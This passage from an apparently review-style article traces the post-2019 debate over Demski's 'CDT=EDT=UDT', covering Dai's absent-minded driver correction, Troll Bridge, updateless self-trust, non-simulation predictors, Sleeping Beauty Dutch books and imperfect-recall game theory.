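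Piccione and Rubinstein thought the driver's plan conflicted with what she would want to do once on the road. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that she has different considerations at the two stages, but that there is no inconsistency. The tie in the table supports them, at least for a driver who treats her choice as affecting only the intersection she is at.

### Wei Dai's correction

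Demski wrote in the post that "UDT=CDT+SIA" was only an abbreviation. Strictly, he said, the optimal UDT policies are a subset of the CDT+SIA policies, since CDT+SIA also allows some policies that are not optimal. He thought this was because UDT 1.0 was equal to CDT+SIA, and UDT 1.1 added the ability to coordinate a whole policy.

Wei Dai, who had devised both versions, objected in the comments on *CDT=EDT=UDT*. He changed the driver's payoffs to 1 for exiting at the first intersection, 0 for exiting at the second, and 2 for continuing past both. Obviously, she should always continue and collect 2.

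But suppose a causal driver with SIA expects to always exit. She never gets to the second intersection, so she is certain that she is at the first. If she continues this once, she will exit at the second and get 0 instead of 1. So she exits, and her policy passes Taylor's test. Dai called this reasoning "obviously crazy".

The test is even weaker than his example suggests. With these payoffs, continuing with probability p is worth 1 − p + 2p² in advance. This is lowest at p = 1/4, where it equals 0.875. At that policy the driver makes one visit to the first intersection and an average of a quarter of a visit to the second, which gives these scores:

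- Exiting scores 1 × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 1.
- Continuing scores 1 × (¼ × 2) + ¼ × 2 = 1.

The actions are tied, so the worst policy available to her also counts as a CDT+SIA policy. The proof uses only the first-order effect of a small change, and that effect is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

UDT 1.0 gives the right answer. The driver has only one possible observation, so she compares the result if her program returns "continue" on that input (2) with the result if it returns "exit" (1). This undermines Demski's explanation of the gap, because there is no second observation for UDT 1.1 to coordinate with. An evidential driver with SSA also continues, since she treats her choice as settling what she does at both intersections.

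However, EDT+SSA as Oesterheld defined it can fail when instances of the agent have different observations. Suppose the two copies who see the numbers 1 and 2 now each get $10 if both choose A, $5 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. A policy of choosing B on either number passes Oesterheld's test, because a copy who considers switching to A assumes that the other copy will still choose B. An agent using UDT 1.0 need not assume this. If she thinks that her program probably returns the same output on both numbers, she chooses A. She still needs UDT 1.1 when the copies have to choose differently, as in the case that led Dai to revise his theory.

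Dai therefore replaced the equation with an ordering by how well each kind of agent coordinates with itself:

UDT 1.0 > EDT+SSA > CDT+SIA.

Dai was slightly tentative about the first step, writing that UDT 1.0 can "probably" coordinate across different observations. Demski replied "Agreed" and added two notes to the post, one marking "UDT 1.0 = CDT+SIA" as incorrect and the other giving Dai's ordering in place of the three-way equation.

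Dai also questioned whether self-locating belief served any purpose in the evidential half of the equation. In a comment under Taylor's post, he observed that Oesterheld's agent divides the probability of each history among her instances and then adds it back together, which he called a "null operation". He considered setting aside the histories that do not contain her observation "useless busywork" at best, and at worst a step that stopped her coordinating with instances that observed something else. Dai thought that if she skipped that step and held more realistic beliefs about what those other instances would do, the result would be close to UDT 1.0.

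Oesterheld largely agreed. He answered that the only reason for the division was to obtain a version of EDT, which people traditionally expect to come with self-locating beliefs. He added, "From a purely mathematical point of view, I think it's nonsense." He did not see a good way for an evidential agent to coordinate across observations, because she may prefer different policies after different observations. He thought she would need to judge policies ex ante to have consistent preferences over them.

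## 2019 to 2026: Demski's retreat and the later theorems

Dai's correction concerned the part of *CDT=EDT=UDT* that Demski had taken from Taylor and Oesterheld. The rest of the post proposed research into how an agent who has to learn about the world could come to make updateless choices. Taylor's agent, by contrast, already knows how her environment works, and an updateless agent needs a fixed prior.

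Demski called a theory "static" if it judges choices in a fully described problem, and "dynamic" if it judges how well an agent improves with experience. Dutch book arguments are static, since they rule out any guaranteed loss. The dynamic counterpart is a regret bound, which only limits how much an agent can lose. Demski named a dynamic counterpart for CDT and EDT, but he put question marks beside UDT and Taylor's model.

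### Learning from choices never made

Demski could name one counterpart, logical induction decision theory (LIDT). A logical inductor is an algorithm that learns probabilities for mathematical and empirical statements by running a kind of betting market. Simple programs called traders bet on the statements, and the market prices serve as probabilities. An LIDT agent takes the action with the highest expected utility conditional on her taking it.

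Suppose the agent plays transparent Newcomb many times against a perfect predictor, so she never finds out what happens if she takes both boxes when both are full. If a trader who starts with a lot of money bets that this would be catastrophic, the agent will one-box. If such a trader bets that it would be wonderful, she will two-box, and then she sees both boxes full only when she one-boxes as a random experiment. Neither trader ever loses, because the market never settles the bet. The agent's starting beliefs therefore determine what she does, however long she plays.

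She also becomes almost certain that she one-boxes whenever she sees a full box, even if her program would two-box. Demski found this "jarring". The simulated agent does take both full boxes, but Omega then shuts the simulation down, so the real agent learns nothing from it.

Demski had thought that an agent could have no data about choices she never makes. He now saw two sources:

- She can run her own program on observations she has not made, and see what it does.
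- She can watch what happens in rounds when her program *would* have taken both full boxes. In those rounds she finds the large box empty and earns less than when her program would have one-boxed.

He admitted that he had not managed to combine these into a working algorithm. Another obstacle was that a logical inductor accepts whatever it observes or calculates. If a trader works out some digits of π, the agent has no way to suspect that she is in a simulation where Omega has tampered with the calculation, and the equation depends on this sort of doubt.

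### Doubts about updatelessness

By June 2019 Demski doubted UDT itself. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* he pointed out that thinking is a kind of updating, since an agent who finds a proof has learned something. To be updateless about mathematics, she would have to choose her policy before doing much thinking. But a logical inductor's early beliefs have almost no guarantee of quality, so she might choose a terrible policy.

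Other agents make the problem worse. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. An updateless driver can commit to going straight, and an opponent who knows this will swerve. A commenter showed how extra thinking can make the updateless driver lose. Suppose a human plays against a UDT agent that has vastly more computing power. The human drives straight, expecting the agent to predict this and conclude that it should swerve. The agent loses because it treats the human's predicted choice as settled.

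Two updateless agents each want to commit before the other, which Demski called "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Players normally learn from experience what to expect of each other, but an updateless agent sets her experience aside. Demski still thought it wise to be updateless about ordinary facts. For other matters, he suggested that agents might learn to solve the problems that UDT solves, without following UDT from the start.

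In *November 2019 Research Thoughts*, Demski (2019) wrote that he had turned towards learning theory in about December 2018, shortly before he posted "CDT=EDT=UDT" in January. He had since given up the goal of combining UDT with logical induction. He and Oesterheld were studying decision markets, in which a market of competing predictors guides an agent's choices, but they had no significant results yet. His note withdrawing his endorsement of the January post's direction is undated and gives no reason.

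### The revised Dutch book

In 2020 Demski returned to the claim that CDT and EDT should agree, with a new version of his Dutch book. In Death in Damascus, with survival worth 1, the causal agent again settles on even odds. Before she decides, she expects Death to be waiting wherever she goes. While deciding, she gives herself an even chance of surviving either way. The bookmaker makes two offers:

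- Before she decides, she can pay 0.2 for a bet that takes effect only if she runs. It pays ½ minus her utility, which is ½ if she dies. She expects to die if she runs, so the bet is worth ½ × ½ = 0.25 to her and she buys it.
- While she is deciding, she can sell the bet back for 0.1. If she considers running, she now expects a utility of ½, so the bet is worth ½ − ½ = 0. If she considers staying, the bet is void. She sells it either way, and has lost 0.1.

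The same method works for any action that has positive probability and whose causal and evidential values differ. It also avoids a weakness in the earlier version, where an evidential agent might have accepted the losing bets too. Here an evidential agent who runs would keep her bet, because she still expects it to pay ½.

Alex Mennen objected that the argument depends on where the positive probability comes from. Suppose the agent intends to stay and runs only when a forced experiment makes her. Her decision to sell applies only if she carries out her intention, and in that case the bet is worthless anyway. If the experiment makes her run, she still holds the bet and profits from it, so her loss isn't guaranteed. Suppose instead that she is unsure what she will do because she expects new information. If the bet refers to her present expectations, she may have no reason to sell it, and if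 it refers to her later ones, she would not buy it.

Demski replied that CDT is supposed to advise every agent, including one who experiments. The experimenting agent may escape the loss, he said, but CDT still recommends the losing trades to her. This is a fair reply to someone who sees CDT as advice for all agents, but less so to someone who only wants to build an agent that does well.

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports equating only two of the three theories. Demski argued that EDT is dynamically consistent when payoffs depend on the actions an agent actually takes and not on her policy. Counterfactual mugging, transparent Newcomb and XOR blackmail all violate that condition.

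### Counterfactuals and updatelessness apart again

A problem called Troll Bridge kept Demski from concluding that everyone should use EDT. In this problem, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as an inconsistency in her own logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and an explosion is worth −10.

An evidential agent who reasons by proof never crosses. She supposes that she has a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. With such a proof, she would cross only if her logic were inconsistent, and then the troll would blow up the bridge. She has now shown that if she can prove crossing leads to an explosion, then it does. By Löb's theorem, she can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so she doesn't cross.

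In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021), Demski proposed that an agent's counterfactual expectations should match her conditional ones without being calculated from them. Suppose she independently expects 10 from crossing. When she imagines a proof that crossing is disastrous, her conditional expectation falls, but her counterfactual one need not. She might therefore still cross for a good reason, so the argument for an explosion fails. She never gets the proof, so the two expectations never actually differ.

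Demski had not found a way to build such an agent, again partly because of the lack of data about untaken actions. Suppose the small box in Newcomb's problem holds $1 and a perfect predictor may put $10 in the large one. An agent who one-boxes and gets $10 can believe that two-boxing would have earned her $11. If she two-boxes and gets $1, she can believe that one-boxing would have earned her nothing. Her experience never contradicts either belief. Demski hoped to replace these beliefs with something like conditional bets, which are cancelled if the agent does not take the action. A view of the problem would then be judged only on its predictions about the action she took.

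The post ends with a list of open problems. Demski put the original Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus and Troll Bridge under "Counterfactuals", and counterfactual mugging, transparent Newcomb and XOR blackmail under "Logical Updatelessness". He said none of his new proposals would deal with problems of the second kind. In January 2019 he had thought it "very likely wrong" to treat the two subjects separately, and the equation was his attempt to join them.

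### Updateless agents that trust themselves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) asked when an updateless agent would want to change her own decision-making. They assumed that a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour. So for every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and has the same value. An agent using UDT 1.1, who compares whole policies, therefore never strictly prefers to modify herself.

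UDT 1.0 needs stronger assumptions, because an agent who chooses one action at a time may coordinate badly with herself and want to become a UDT 1.1 agent. Demski and colleagues still preferred version 1.0 as a model, since no realistic agent can choose all her future actions in one calculation. Under their main theorem, she can trust her later choices without knowing what they will be, but she must know how good they will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.

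They also examined when an updateless agent should act as if she had updated. In their version of counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays her $100 if she would have paid on heads. The coin's bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses.

- If Omega considers what she would do after seeing *those* tosses, she should use them to estimate the bias. Paying is worthwhile if the probability of heads is below 10/11.
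- If Omega considers what she would do after every possible set of tosses and averages the results, she should always pay. Being willing to pay after a particular set of tosses earns an average of $50 for each unit of that set's probability, and costs at most $10.

In the first version, she should use the evidence because her response to it affects only what happens after that evidence. In the second, her response also affects what she receives after other tosses.

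Demski and colleagues wanted an agent to treat mathematical discoveries in the same way, but did not know how to define a mathematical "observation" that would make this work. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier produced a version of UDT that they described as not very good. In 2025, no satisfactory theory had yet replaced the question marks of 2019.

### Predictors that are not simulations

Taylor's model has a copy of the agent wherever something depends on her choice. Cooper and colleagues started from Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem and asked how far self-locating beliefs can help a causal agent when the predictor is not a copy. They describe the predictor with a "dependence function", which gives the probability of each of the predictor's actions for every policy the agent might have. If the predictor copies her exactly, its probabilities are the same as hers.

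Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Dorothea cooperates with probability p. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. She gets 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. In one version, Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability

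F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so under SIA, Dorothea gives probability 6/7 to being a simulation and 1/7 to being the real one.

If she is a simulation, her action matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises Theodora's probability of cooperating by 2/3. This gains Dorothea 3 if Theodora cooperates at her other awakening, so it is worth 4F(p)p(1 − p) on average. If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2. Her expected gain from cooperating is therefore

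6/7 × 4F(p)p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2.

If this is zero, she has no reason to change a mixed policy. If it is negative when p = 0, she has no reason to stop defecting.

| Probability of cooperating | Expected utility judged in advance | Can a causal agent with SIA keep to it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy passes the test, but so does the worst one, at 0.36. Dai's objection about the absent-minded driver thus applies here too.

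How well the method works in general depends on the dependence function:

- **Polynomial:** A finite number of simulations can reproduce the predictor exactly if its probabilities are polynomials in the agent's probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. The *ex ante* optimal policy is then always among those a causal agent can keep to.
- **Continuous:** Simulations can approximate the predictor as closely as one likes. As the approximation improves, some sequence of causal policies approaches the set of optimal ones.
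- **Differentiable:** The agent needs to model only how the predictor would respond to small changes in her policy. She can even do without simulations, by giving more probability to "being" the parts of the world that respond more strongly to her. The optimal policy again passes the test.

In another version of the twins' problem, Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). No finite number of simulations can reproduce a square root, but because the function is differentiable, Dorothea can give probability 5/6 to being Theodora at one of her awakenings, which is enough reason for her to cooperate.

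These probabilities are harder to accept as beliefs about where Dorothea is. Theodora need not be running any simulations, and many different sets of probabilities would do equally well. To calculate them, Dorothea must also know how Theodora responds to changes in her policy. With that knowledge, Dorothea could simply work out the best policy in advance.

The method fails for some predictors that respond abruptly. Suppose cooperating costs an agent $1, and a predictor makes two separate checks on her. Each check reports cooperation only if she is *certain* to cooperate, and the predictor fines her $10 if both report defection. Her best policy is to always cooperate.

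But a causal agent who expects to cooperate considers changing one thing at a time. If she is one of the checks, changing that check's report does no harm, because the other check still reports cooperation. If she is the real agent, defecting saves her $1. So she defects, however small her probability of being the real agent.

Cooper and colleagues proved that in some problems of this kind, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy acceptable to a causal agent. Her beliefs are "reasonable" if they give some probability to her being any exact copy of herself that may exist, and none to her being in an impossible situation. They also showed that their positive results require the predictor's separate actions to be independent once its policy is fixed.

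### Dutch books against both pairings

The equation pairs CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing. Philosophers have constructed Dutch books against each pairing.

Conitzer published his Dutch book in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015), four years before Demski's post. Beauty wakes on Monday in a white or a black room, depending on a coin toss. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room isn't grey.

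| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Bet on Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Bet on Tuesday | None | +9 | +9 | None |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

When Beauty wakes in a white room, she rules out the last column and gives each of the others probability 1/3. Halfers and thirders agree on this, because each remaining history has one white room. The rooms are symmetrical, so an evidential Beauty treats accepting in the white room as evidence that she also accepts in a black room. She values the bet at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4 and accepts. A causal Beauty counts only the current bet, values it at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2, and refuses.

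Briggs had proved that evidential halfers are safe from Dutch books, but Conitzer pointed out that her proof assumes Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Oesterheld's rule also avoids the trap. His agent holds fixed what she does in black rooms, so she gets −2, like the causal Beauty. But Conitzer finds it unreasonable for her to ignore such strong evidence about her own behaviour. If you see someone treat a person on her left kindly, you expect her to treat people on her right kindly too.

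An agent using UDT 1.0 can take the evidence into account and still refuse. She keeps all four histories in her calculation, so she values accepting in rooms of both colours at ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. The evidential Beauty goes wrong because she learns about her choice in black rooms after ruling out the only history in which that choice loses money.

In *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, Korzukhin (2020) used a generalised Sleeping Beauty problem to construct a Dutch book against causal thirders. He blames CDT for letting the value of outcomes the agent knows to be impossible affect her choice. Christopher Hitchcock had already shown how to exploit causal halfers, so Korzukhin concludes that CDT is open to a Dutch book whether the agent is a halfer or a thirder. Briggs had a Dutch book against evidential thirders, and Korzukhin takes the combined results as an argument for halfing.

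*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) also defends halfing. It answers Hitchcock by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory to use in Beauty's situation, but this argument does not protect an evidential halfer from Conitzer's bets.

### When the theories coincide

Game theorists study the same questions using games of imperfect recall, in which a player may forget what she knew or did. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) set out a hierarchy that Oesterheld and Conitzer had proved. Every optimal policy is an "EDT equilibrium", meaning the player cannot do better by changing her response to any single observation. Every EDT equilibrium is also a "CDT equilibrium", which matches Taylor's test. However, some EDT equilibria are not optimal, and some CDT equilibria are not EDT equilibria.

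Berker and colleagues also list cases in which the differences disappear. EDT and CDT equilibria coincide if no observation can occur twice in the same history. EDT equilibria and optimal policies coincide if the player has only one possible observation. Counterfactual mugging meets both conditions if Omega simulates the agent only after the coin result for which it does not ask her for money, so all three theories agree in that version. The absent-minded driver may make the same observation twice, which is why a causal driver can settle on a policy that an evidential driver would reject.

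In practice, policies that pass the weaker tests are easier to find than optimal ones. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large problem. A CDT equilibrium is a policy that no small change improves to first order, and standard optimisation methods can search for one. Tewolde and colleagues tested such methods on 61 problems, including some in which an agent cannot tell whether it is in a simulated test. A commercial solver that guarantees an optimal policy failed on all but tiny problems. Regret matching, a family of algorithms that favour actions that would have done better so far, often found CDT equilibria orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent. Its policies were at least as good as those found by gradient descent, and often better,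 but they were not guaranteed to be optimal.
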